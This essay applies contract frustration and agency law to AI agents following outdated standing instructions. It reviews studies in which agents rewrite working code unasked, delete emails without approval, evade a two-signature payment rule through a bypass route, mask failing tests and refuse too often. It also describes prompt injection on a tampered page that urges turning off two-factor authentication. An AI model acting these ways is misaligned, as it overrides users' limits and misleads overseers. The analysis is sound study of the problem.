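### Leaving the parties where they are

The case for *Chandler* rests on people's ability to plan before anything goes wrong. Goldberg (2011), in *After Frustration*, argues that English and American law were both mistaken to focus on justice after the event instead. In his view, the newer rules are hard to interpret and hard to contract out of. He finds that people who write contracts for work on existing buildings reject the Restatement's rule for what happens if the building is destroyed, and choose *Chandler*'s.

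This is good evidence about the people who write those contracts. A builder who knows he will keep whatever has fallen due can ask for payment in stages that roughly match his costs. If the building burns down, the two sides have little to dispute, and nobody has to value half-finished work. An editor of the *Law Quarterly Review*, whom Woodward quotes, had already pointed out that parties could protect themselves with insurance or special terms. Some did so in 1902. *A Coronation Seat Case*, a newspaper report from that year on Papers Past, describes a buyer who won a refund because his terms plainly promised one.

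Goldberg's evidence is weaker for people like Krell and Henry, who made their contract in two short letters. They probably gave no thought to what the payment date would mean if the procession did not take place, and if so, the date does not show how they wanted to divide that risk. Parties who want *Chandler*'s rule can still adopt it with a one-line clause saying that payments already due are not refundable.

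Certainty is also a better argument against judicial discretion than against sharing the loss. Under the 1943 Act, the owner in the example cannot know whether he will keep £25 or nothing until a judge decides. Equal division gives one answer, though the parties must agree on what the owner reasonably spent and what the benches are still worth. Agreeing on those figures may cost more than it saves when the loss is only £30, but it would usually be worth the trouble for a large engineering order.

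### Sharing the loss

The NSW Law Reform Commission favoured splitting the loss equally because neither party had caused the event that destroyed the basis of their contract. An equal split may still be wrong if one party was better placed to insure, as a marine carrier often is. But if the contract does not show who took the risk, and neither party was much better placed to deal with it, no other split is easier to justify.

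A second reason is that a judge who must give one side everything may refuse to end a contract, even when the claim is deserving, because the other side would suffer too much. Chapman thought that American courts seemed unable to find any alternative to simple discharge. Lord Simon had raised the same difficulty about leases in the Hull warehouse case. Wirtz would let the claimant choose release, but only if it paid the other side whatever compensation justice required. Under such a rule, the judge in the European Medicines Agency's case could have considered ending the lease and making the agency compensate the landlord for part of its lost income.

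That might have been fairer than holding the agency to a lease of offices it could no longer occupy. It would also have encouraged many tenants with weaker cases to sue in the hope of a discount, and landlords would have had to price that risk into every long lease. Sharing is easier to defend for money already wasted than for future rent, because the parties can add up the fixed cost of the benches in the example, while the income from twenty years of a lease depends on guesses about the market. Splitting wasted spending equally is probably the best default rule for ordinary contracts, provided the parties remain free to choose another.

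### Sharing by statute in the pandemic

These rules apply only after a contract has ended, so they could not help the many tenants in 2020 who wanted to keep their premises. Some other countries could reduce the rent while the lease continued. In *Covid-19 as a Supervening Event in Leases of Non-Residential Property*, Rojas Elgueta and Mauro describe an Italian measure that halved the rent of gyms, swimming pools and sports facilities from March to July 2020. A gym whose rent was normally €4,000 a month owed €10,000 for those five months instead of €20,000.

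The Italian legislation did not mention a similar cut for restaurants and shops, and some judges thought that this omission ruled out a reduction. A court in Milan disagreed in May 2021, reasoning that it would be unconstitutional to help gyms but not other closed businesses. One decision in Rome held that good faith required landlords and tenants to renegotiate, and that a judge could set the rent if they failed. Other decisions there denied any such duty. Appeal judges in São Paulo were also inconsistent. Some reduced the rent, some postponed part of it, and at least one decision held that the law allowed only termination. Judges with the power to share a loss can evidently be as unpredictable as critics of sharing fear.

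In England, the government and other organisations urged businesses to co-operate, but Mitchell concludes in *What does Covid-19 teach us about English contract law?* that this did not influence the courts. Parliament eventually dealt with the remaining rent arrears in the Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022. The Act covered unpaid rent for periods between 21 March 2020 and July 2021, or early August in Wales, when the law required the tenant's business to close wholly or partly. If the landlord and tenant could not agree, either could go to arbitration, and the arbitrator could write off some or all of the debt, reduce the interest or allow up to 24 months to pay.

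Arbitrators first had to decide whether the tenant's business was viable, or would become viable with relief. If neither was true, they had to dismiss the case. Otherwise they applied two principles: an award should preserve the viable business as far as the landlord's solvency allowed, and the tenant should pay in full and without delay as far as the first principle allowed. Relief therefore depended on what the tenant could afford, and arbitrators did not have to divide the debt equally.

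Each side could make a formal proposal. If both proposals were consistent with the principles, the arbitrator had to choose the more consistent one, and if only one was consistent, the arbitrator had to adopt it. Suppose a restaurant owed £60,000 and proposed to pay half, while its landlord wanted the full sum over twelve months. If the restaurant could survive the landlord's timetable, it would have to pay everything. If it could pay the full sum and survive, but only over 24 months, neither proposal would be consistent with the principles, and the arbitrator could set that timetable instead. These rules gave both sides a reason to make moderate proposals, but they also meant that a healthy business would normally get no more than extra time to pay.

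The period for starting an arbitration lasted only six months, until September 2022. The Act also excluded rent that a tenant had already paid. A café owner who had borrowed money to pay on time could recover nothing, while a neighbour who had withheld the same rent might have part of it written off.

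## How AI agents now treat instructions that circumstances have overtaken

Software teams now give much of their routine work to AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and send messages on someone's behalf. People often give these agents standing instructions, which apply repeatedly until somebody withdraws them. An agent may keep following such an instruction long after circumstances have changed.

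An instruction can go out of date in two ways. A stale instruction was correct when written, but later facts contradict it. A lapsed instruction no longer binds because its purpose has gone, even if the agent could still follow it. Lapsed instructions more closely resemble Henry's contract for the rooms in Pall Mall, but the most direct experiments concern stale ones.

### How instructions reach an agent, and how models rank them

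A language model responds to a body of text called its context. The company that makes an agent puts a system prompt at the beginning. Users and teams can add an instruction file, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. Some agents also have a memory made up of notes from earlier sessions. Most of what an agent finds out while working, such as the contents of a web page or a program, enters the context as tool output.

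*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that developers train models to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. This ranking guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a web page, for example, so that an agent reading the page will obey it.

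Evidence against an old instruction usually reaches the agent as tool output. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, puts a project's instructions, stored in CLAUDE.md, into a user message with a preamble telling the model it "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, loads AGENTS.md in a similar way, without the emphatic preamble. The project's code enters the context only when the agent opens it.

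In principle, the ranking should not cause trouble here, because it concerns whose orders a model obeys, not which facts it believes. A model could treat the code as good evidence of how a project works without treating it as a source of orders.

### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Teams often neglect the files that configure AI tools. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8 per cent of these files had never changed since being added. For 24 days, a file in the Codex CLI repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

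Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might require agents to report progress with `print`, while every module used Python's logging system. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature to each project that required four or five choices between the two conventions. Each agent did every project twice with the file alone and twice with an extra sentence in the user's instructions, for a total of 320 runs.

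Without the extra sentence, 90.1 per cent of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2 per cent followed the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs 86.2 per cent of its choices still matched the file. In one reply it said the existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the conflict as a fault in the code rather than as evidence that the file was outdated.

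Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. Adding it raised the share of choices matching the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent and stopped the rewriting. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

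Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to the ranking of instructions above tool output. Their results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they did not test the same outdated line delivered as tool output.

Following the file was also less clearly a mistake than the figures suggest. A team may have moved its code to logging and forgotten the file, or it may have just decided to adopt `print` and updated the file first, and the conflict looks the same either way. In the experiment the file was always the outdated source, so the extra sentence always gave the right answer. If a team had just written a rule against storing money as floating-point numbers because its old code made rounding errors, the same sentence would be an instruction to keep copying the errors. Rewriting working code that nobody asked the agent to change is much harder to defend than following the file.

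### Rules, and descriptions worded as rules

Instruction files mix rules with descriptions, which is part of the problem. Xu and Wu give "Run the tests before you commit" as an example of a rule and "We use print for progress messages" as an example of a description. An agent can check the description against the code, but it can't check the rule that way. If nobody has run the tests for a month, people have been breaking the rule, but that does not make it false.

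An instruction's wording often doesn't show whether it is a rule or a description. "Use print() for progress messages" is grammatically a command, but its author may only have been recording how the code looked that day. California judges had a similar difficulty with saloon leases when they had to decide whether a clause restricted the tenant to one business or only mentioned the business he planned to run. They could look for clues in the rest of the lease, but a line in an instruction file may have little around it to show what its author meant.

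### Directions to a folder that no longer exists

Some descriptions are easier to check because they name something that either exists or doesn't. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses three outdated lines from real projects. One gave a command for running tests, another the place to put a new component, and the third the file that held a piece of code. Each pointed to a location that had since changed, and remained through at least two later edits of its file.

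The researchers planted small bugs in the projects and asked Claude Code, running one of two models, to fix them. Across 732 runs, they left the outdated line in place in some, corrected it in others and removed it in the rest. The table shows how often the agent used the old location.

| Outdated line | Left in place | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
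| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agent's behavior depended most on whether the task required the thing the line described. Every repair in the first project ended with running tests, so the agent nearly always used the old command. None of the repairs in the third project needed the file that had moved. In the second project, the agent used the old folder most often when the bug report was vague, in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function.

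In 19 of 40 runs with the more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent first checked its repair with a test run that contained no tests. The old test command could fail without any visible error because the agent had piped its output through another command that reported success. The agent still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a study of results alone would have found no harm.

In 130 of the 133 runs where the agent used an old location, it went on to find the right one, usually by searching. It told the user about the mismatch in only 21 runs and never suggested correcting the line. No agent edited an instruction file in any run of the experiment. That restraint is partly reasonable, since the task was to fix a bug and an agent should be cautious about changing its own instructions. But mentioning the problem would have taken one sentence, and the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment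 reported conflicts reliably once a user had asked them to.

The study covers only three lines and one company's models. Its outdated lines also resemble the burnt music hall more than the cancelled procession, because an agent cannot run tests in a folder that does not exist and has to look for another way.

### News that arrives after a decision

An agent may also make a sound choice that later events overtake. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces a power cut that will affect the restaurant's district.

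Checking the facts carefully at 13:05 cannot remove this risk. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time *t* is at most e^(−λ*t*), even if someone checked it at the start. The risk is greater for standing instructions because they may apply for months. If an instruction depends on a fact that changes at a rate of 1 per cent a day, the fact has only about a 41 per cent chance of still holding after 90 days.

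The researchers tested this with invented decisions and news. In one set of 128 decisions, half should have changed. Models that received the decisive notice changed their decision in 90.6 to 100 per cent of cases. Getting the notice to the right decision was harder, because it might name only the substation that supplied the restaurant's district. A search based on the text of the decision delivered 62 per cent of the decisive notices, and 92 per cent when a model had also written down at the outset which events would upset the plan.

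Weaker models abandoned plans too easily. When given every related notice for the 64 decisions that should have stood, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all 64, but Qwen3-235B kept 26 and Ministral 8B only 12. The two weaker models abandoned every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began.

The high switching rates do not contradict Xu and Wu. In this experiment, the software showed the model the news and prompted it to either keep or change its own choice. Nobody had ordered the model to go to the restaurant, and an agent in the middle of a task does not usually get such a prompt to reconsider.

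### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent passed a pair only if it completed the sound task and refused or asked for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acted would score zero.

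The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks but correctly held back on only 59.1 per cent of the others. They did worst on conflicting evidence, averaging about 28 per cent. Many of these models now have successors that may do better.

Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning appeared during the work, agents in 74 per cent of the failures had seen it in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway. Claude Code did much the same when it identified the conflict in its files and then followed the outdated file.

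### Instructions that are possible to follow but pointless

None of these experiments gives an agent a standing instruction that is still accurate but no longer serves a purpose. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents could still edit the code, as Henry could still have sat in the rooms, but they no longer had a reason to. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

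Telling an agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it helped little or made things worse. It worked much better to add that the agent could report the bug as already fixed and change nothing. With that permission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 80.5 per cent of cases, compared with 65.5 per cent when it was told only to reproduce the bug first. It recognised that the bug was gone about equally often under both instructions, so its main difficulty seems to have been that it did not treat doing nothing as a successful result.

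An agent that is more willing to treat a task as pointless will also abandon more tasks that still matter. When the researchers tested bugs that an earlier attempt had failed to fix properly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left 70.7 per cent of them alone without the permission to do nothing, and 81.3 per cent with it.

This experiment only approximates a test of lapsed purpose, because each bug report was a single request rather than a standing instruction and contained the false claim that the bug existed.

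Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, included obsolete rules among 34 kinds of rule that they thought people could justifiably break. In their invented cases, users asked a chatbot for help getting round such rules, and the models declined 75.4 per cent of the time. In more than half of these refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience, although the automated grader tended to overstate this. The results cover unjust and badly applied rules as well as obsolete ones, and they concern other people's rules, not instructions that the model itself was following.

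Lapsed instructions are harder to detect than stale ones. Suppose a team tells its agent never to release software on a Friday, because the support desk is closed at weekends. The desk then starts opening every day. Nothing in the code contradicts the instruction, so the agent can keep following it indefinitely. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) argues that neither age nor disuse makes a written instruction obsolete, and that the reasoning behind it determines whether it should stay. An agent given only the words "never release on a Friday" doesn't know that the support desk's hours matter. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the rule alone and others the rule with its reason, then telling both groups about the new hours.

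Agents can fail even when a user expressly withdraws an instruction, which should be much easier to handle. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents on projects in which users cancelled some steps and reordered others. Working from the conversation alone, without extra reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38 per cent of the projects without error. An accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps raised this to 55 per cent, and software that refused forbidden actions raised it to 98 per cent. These scores also count other errors, such as repeating finished work, so they do not show how often cancelled steps caused the failure.

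### Dropping an instruction that still applies

Agents also make the opposite error, dropping an instruction that still applies. When a long session fills the context, the agent's software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction). In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies at first. The summary then leaves out that condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

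Summaries seem particularly likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions with programming agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as instructions about what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from a more gradual problem, in which a model follows a prohibition less reliably as the conversation grows, even though the prohibition is still in its context.

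These agents forgot an instruction or gave it too little weight, rather than concluding that it had lost its purpose. The effect on the user may be the same, and an agent that has forgotten a restriction cannot tell the user that it is breaking it.

Where a restriction appears can also matter. In an example from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a small model, Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. When the rule was in an internal document, the model stopped twice, but after a second reminder to continue it released the money through a procedure meant only for payments that the bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule directly, the model still had not paid after six reminders. One example proves little about agents in general, but this one fits the ranking of sources. A model that gives less weight to documents may disregard a valid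 rule in them as readily as evidence that an old instruction is wrong.

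## When an AI agent should treat a standing instruction as lapsed

An AI agent that books a room every week acts for somebody else, like a secretary or an estate agent. The closest legal rule for a lapsed instruction therefore comes from agency law rather than contract law.

### When an agent's authority ends

Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's authority can end by agreement with the principal, the person the agent acts for. It also ends, even if nobody cancels the instruction, when circumstances have changed in a way that should tell a reasonable agent that the principal "no longer would assent" to what the agent is doing. Because the test is what the agent should conclude, authority can end even if a careless agent has not noticed the change.

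Suppose a shopkeeper tells his assistant to buy ice every Friday for the fish counter. He then removes the counter and forgets to mention the ice. An assistant who sees every morning that the counter is gone no longer has authority to buy the ice.

This test is much easier to satisfy than the one for frustration. The assistant does not have to show that nearly all the value of the ice has gone, or that nobody foresaw the end of the fish counter. The lower standard makes sense because a principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority whenever he likes, even if he has agreed not to. An assistant who stops buying unwanted ice takes nothing from the shopkeeper, unlike a court that ends a contract and deprives the other side of something it bargained for.

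Under section 2.01, an agent has authority if he reasonably believes, at the time he acts, that the principal wishes him to act in that way. An order given in January is therefore good evidence of what the shopkeeper wants in June, but it does not settle the question. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces in part, the agent should consider the principal's objectives as well as his words when interpreting the order. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, he should read the order as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances he knows about.

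An agent also has a duty to obey lawful instructions. Section 3.09 can end his authority to carry out an order, but it can't give him authority to do something he was forbidden to do. When the reason for buying ice disappears, the assistant loses his authority to buy it. But suppose the shopkeeper has forbidden him to lend out the van because it is uninsured, and then insures it. The assistant can't rely on section 3.09 to lend the van to a neighbour. He would need a reasonable belief that the shopkeeper now wants him to lend it, and the new insurance policy is weak evidence of that.

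These rules do not apply directly to software, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. They are still a better model than frustration for deciding when an AI agent should stop, and the difference between orders and prohibitions carries over particularly well.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three reasons why an instruction may not apply: it conflicts with an instruction of higher authority, a later message of the same authority has superseded it, or the model suspects that it is a mistake. A later message can supersede an instruction without contradicting it, by changing the context so that the instruction becomes irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the earlier context still matters, the model should lean towards assuming that it does, while considering how much time has passed.

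A user who writes "the class is cancelled" has probably superseded an instruction to book a room for it. It is less clear that the instruction has lapsed if the agent reads about the cancellation on a website, because a web page is tool output and normally has no authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 change that lets models sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no further change to the ranking of instructions.

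The list has no separate entry for an instruction that has outlived its purpose. The nearest guidance is a rule that models should respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If an instruction seems unrelated to what the user wants, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. If an agent can't tell what the user wants, it should try to keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant proposes archiving them instead so that the user can get them back.

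OpenAI also limits how far a model may act on its own view of the user's purpose. An agent must work within an agreed scope, which covers the tasks it may pursue, the costs it may incur and when it must stop for approval. In one example, an assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip. The agent needs approval to go outside the scope, even if doing so seems best for the user.

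Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. This is probably the most useful rule for standing instructions, because it works even if neither the agent nor the user notices that anything has changed. If a weekly booking instruction expires at the end of each term, it can waste at most one term's money.

Models do not always follow published guidance. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Model Spec at 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, and 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o. These figures cover the whole document, so they do not show how either model treats lapsed instructions.

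### Asking the contract questions about an instruction

Most of the questions that a judge asks about a frustrated contract are also useful for an instruction, but some need a different answer.

Suppose the manager of a community centre tells an agent to book a hall every Tuesday for a pottery class, and the class later ends. The instruction has lost its purpose if she wanted the hall for the class, but not if she wanted a regular place for the centre's activities. The agent should start with the purpose that her words support, which is the class. It should not start with a purpose as broad as saving the centre money, because that could justify dropping almost any instruction that costs money. American judges refused to treat "mutual profitability" as the purpose of a contract for much the same reason.

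**Did the author have that purpose, or did the agent guess it?** In contract law, frustration of purpose requires that both sides based the contract on that purpose. For an instruction, only the author's purpose matters, so the test is how good the agent's evidence of it is.

Language models are good at this kind of guess when they have a long document to work from. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts and hid a term the parties had negotiated, usually one that dealt with a particular future event. They described the event and asked people and models to predict what the missing term provided. The models were right 88 per cent of the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time, and ordinary readers about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance.

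The models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the wording. This is a problem for instruction files, because people often write an instruction when the usual practice would not suit them. For example, a team that is happy to release software on any day has no reason to mention Fridays. An agent may therefore be most likely to misjudge the purpose of the instructions it finds in a file, and it will often have one line to go on instead of a whole contract.

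**Has the purpose gone, or is it only interrupted?** A court compares the length of an interruption with the length of the contract because it must usually keep or end the whole contract. An agent with a standing instruction to make a weekly booking for a class can decide each week separately. It can skip the booking for a week when the class is not meeting and make the next one as usual.

**Did the author foresee the change?** If the manager wrote "book the hall every week, including school holidays", she had thought about weeks without a class and wanted the room anyway. Silence is harder to interpret. If she cancelled the class only this morning and didn't mention the hall, her silence means very little. If she has approved two of the hall's invoices since cancelling the class, she may have another use for the room, or she may approve invoices without reading them.

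An agent should not treat an instruction as lapsed because of a change the agent itself caused. If a manager tells it to send a weekly appeal for volunteers until the list is full, and the agent fills the list by reducing the number of places, it should not treat the appeal as finished. In contract law, a party cannot claim frustration because of an event it brought about. This rule matters even more for an agent that can edit the records it later consults, because otherwise it could remove the reason for a restriction by changing a file.

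An attacker who cannot give an agent orders may still be able to plant a false statement that the reason for a safeguard has disappeared. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends the assistant to an internal web page for new security procedures, but someone has tampered with the page and added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant is supposed to point this out and ask for confirmation. The claim "two-factor authentication is no longer necessary because we have changed supplier" on such a page deserves the same suspicion, even though it is not an order.

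### Where the comparison with contracts fails

Judges keep frustration narrow mainly to protect the other party, such as the landlord at Canary Wharf who was relying on the rent. An AI agent loses nothing if the manager withdraws her instruction, so there is no reason to make her keep paying for an empty hall until the instruction has lost almost all its value to her.

The owner of the hall does have an interest, but under a separate contract. If the manager has already taken the hall for ten weeks at £300 a week, the centre owes £3,000 whether or not the class takes place. Frustration would probably not help the manager, because a public hall, like the steamship at Spithead, has many ordinary uses. The agent's instruction to make new bookings may have lapsed while the existing bookings still bind the centre, which could be in breach if the agent stopped paying for them.

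The hall may also be able to charge for bookings that the agent should not have made. Under the Restatement of Agency, an outsider can rely on an agent's apparent authority for as long as it is reasonable to believe the agent still has permission. A hall that has accepted the same booking for a year will not know that the class has ended. If a human secretary had kept making the bookings, the centre would probably have to pay. An AI agent should not assume that it can cancel a mistaken booking later without charge.

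Unlike a judge, an agent can usually ask the person who gave the instruction what she wants. The Court of Appeal had to infer from two letters and a notice in a window what Krell and Henry had assumed. The agent can message the manager and get an answer within hours, so it usually doesn't need to make elaborate guesses about her purpose. But questions take up her time, and OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. It is therefore better to ask her one clear question about the hall than to ask her every week to confirm the booking.

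A hirer who wrongly claims frustration can expect the owner to sue, and a court will hear both sides. An agent that wrongly decides an instruction has lapsed acts on that decision at once, without a judge reviewing it, and perhaps nobody finds out. Arbel and Hoffman recommend that courts treat a model's predictions as ordinary evidence that the other side can challenge. Nobody can challenge an agent's prediction unless the agent reports it, so an agent that stops following an instruction should always tell the instruction's author that it has stopped and why.

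### Literal compliance and its critics

The simplest policy would be for an agent to follow every instruction as written until the author changes it. Its advantages are that the author knows what the agent will do, and that an attacker cannot get the agent to drop a rule by claiming the rule has served its purpose. OpenAI's ban on leaving the agreed scope comes close to this policy for actions the user has not approved.

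People forget the instructions they write and leave things out of them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. He asks whether the agent may use any platform or has implicit limits, and when it must come back for the user's consent. The instruction's wording answers neither question. Kolt turns to agency law because it has long dealt with people who have discretion to act for others.

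If the agent reads the instruction according to its purpose, it can infer that the user does not want it to break the law or lose all the money on one gamble. It can also stop if the user no longer needs the $1 million. But the agent then has to judge what the user wants, and the user has to trust that judgement.

Kolt doubts that all of agency law will transfer to AI agents. The law relies partly on principals who watch their agents and can sue them. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well for software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at great speed and scale. The risk of losing his job makes a human assistant careful not to drop an instruction wrongly. An AI agent doesn't face that risk, so it is safer to restrict in advance what it can do than to rely on penalties afterwards.

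Other lawyers question whether models can interpret legal documents reliably. Arbel and Hoffman cite Jonathan Choi, who argues that a model's legal judgments depend heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of model. If he is right, two agents with the same instruction and the same news could disagree about whether it has lapsed. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models consistently gave the same answer under various prompts, but they tested terms in full contracts. Choi's concern is more serious for a short line in an instruction file, which gives a model much less context.

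James Grimmelmann and two colleagues raise a deeper objection, which Arbel and Hoffman also quote, that no experiment can show whether a model has interpreted a legal text correctly because there is no accessible correct answer to compare it with. Hiding a term that the parties wrote avoids this objection for that term, but not for an event that neither party ever considered, which is the usual position in a frustration case. Instructions are easier to study because researchers could ask people who wrote real instructions what they would want after a change of circumstances, then compare their answers with the agents' predictions.

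An agent can safely give weight to an instruction's purpose when that leads it to ask a question or hold off on spending money. But it should follow a prohibition literally until someone with authority lifts it, because if it misjudged the purpose, it would do something its principal had forbidden.

### Comparing the costs

The choice between continuing, asking and stopping also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the author no longer wants the agent to follow the instruction. Let *W* be the cost of following it when she does not want that, and *D* the cost of dropping it when she still wants it. The expected costs are then:

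- *pW* if the agent continues;
- (1 − *p*)*D* if it stops.

Stopping is cheaper when *p* is greater than *D*/(*W* + *D*). If dropping the instruction by mistake would cost nine times as much as following it pointlessly, the agent must be more than 90 per cent sure before stopping. Asking takes a little of the author's time, and there may be a loss while the agent waits. The figures in the three cases below are invented, and in each case a question takes £5 worth of somebody's time.

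#### A room for a cancelled class

Every Friday, the agent books the hall for the following Tuesday at a cost of £300. On Wednesday it reads an email in which the pottery teacher tells her students that the class has ended for good. The agent estimates a 95 per cent chance that the manager no longer wants the hall. If the manager does still want it, perhaps for another class, and the agent hasn't booked it, finding a different room at short notice would cost the centre £600.

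The expected cost of continuing is £285 (0.95 × £300) for the next week alone, and the expected cost of stopping is £30 (0.05 × £600). Asking costs £5, and the manager has two days to reply before the booking is due, so the agent should ask.

If the manager has not replied by Friday, the agent should skip that week's booking and tell her. With these costs, stopping is cheaper whenever the agent is more than two-thirds sure. The agency rule also supports stopping, because the agent should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree to spend the money. But it should not tell the hall that the centre is giving up its regular Tuesday place, because that would be harder to undo and she only instructed it to make bookings.

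#### The same class suspended for three weeks

Suppose the teacher is having an operation and the class will stop for 3 of the year's 52 weeks. The interruption is clearly too short for the whole instruction to have lapsed, and a court would not release a tenant because of it. But no landlord has bargained for the whole year, so the agent can consider each week separately. It still has to decide whether to spend £900 on three evenings when there is no class.

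Those evenings may be worth paying for. If the centre leaves the room free for three weeks, the hall might give the Tuesday place to another group. Suppose 29 weeks of the year remain after the break and another room would cost £40 more each week. Losing the place would then cost £1,160. If there is a 25 per cent chance of losing it, skipping the bookings has an expected cost of £290, much less than the £900 for keeping them. If the chance is 90 per cent, the expected cost is £1,044, so it is cheaper to keep paying for the empty room.

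The hall's staff know whether they will hold the place, so one question should settle the matter. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the answer will mean spending £900, asking has an expected cost of £230, including £5 for the question itself. The agent should give the manager both the answer and the cost, since she may prefer to use the room for something else.

The agent should also record that the instruction is only paused, along with the date when bookings resume. Section 3.09 does not automatically restore authority that has ended under it, and if the agent treated the whole instruction as finished, the class would have no room in the fourth week.

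#### A ban on Friday releases

This time, the software team that bans Friday releases has written down its reason: "because the support desk is closed at weekends". The desk is now open every day, and the agent has a new version ready on Friday morning.

The agent thinks it only 80 per cent likely that the team no longer wants the ban, even though this looks like the clearest of the three cases because the stated reason has gone completely. People often write down only the most obvious reason for a rule. The support desk can answer customers on a Saturday, but it may not be able to repair the software, and the engineers who can may still have their weekends off.

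Waiting until Monday would cost the team £200. If the engineers are away, there is a 5 per cent chance that the new version will fail and cause £40,000 of damage before they return, an expected loss of £2,000. The agent is 80 per cent sure that they are not away, so following the ban has an expected cost of 0.8 × £200, or £160, and releasing the software has an expected cost of 0.2 × £2,000, or £400. Releasing would be cheaper only if the agent were more than 91 per cent sure. It should ask, and wait until Monday if nobody answers.

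| Case | Continue | Ask | Stop | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class cancelled (one week) | £285 | £5 | £30 | Leave out the booking and report it |
| Class suspended (three weeks, 25 per cent chance of losing the place) | £900 | £230 | £290 | Leave out the three bookings and report it |
| Friday ban | £160 | £5 | £400 | Keep to the ban until Monday |

The Friday case becomes harder if the release is urgent. Suppose it fixes a security fault, and a delay until Monday would cost £10,000. The expected cost of following the ban rises to £8,000, while that of releasing is still £400. On these figures the agent should release the software even if it cannot reach anyone, but OpenAI's rule about scope would still require approval.

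The rule is probably right, although following it will sometimes do harm. The agent has estimated all of these figures itself, and an error in any of them could reverse the result. An attacker could also invent both the emergency and the news about the support desk to get a harmful release past the ban. The agent should try harder to reach someone, for example by telephoning the engineer on call. A team that wants the agent to act alone in an emergency can give it permission in advance and define what counts as an emergency.

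The team could also have avoided most of the difficulty by replacing "because" with "while", so that the instruction read "Never release on a Friday while the support desk is closed at weekends". The agent would then have known when the ban ended, rather than only the original reason for it.
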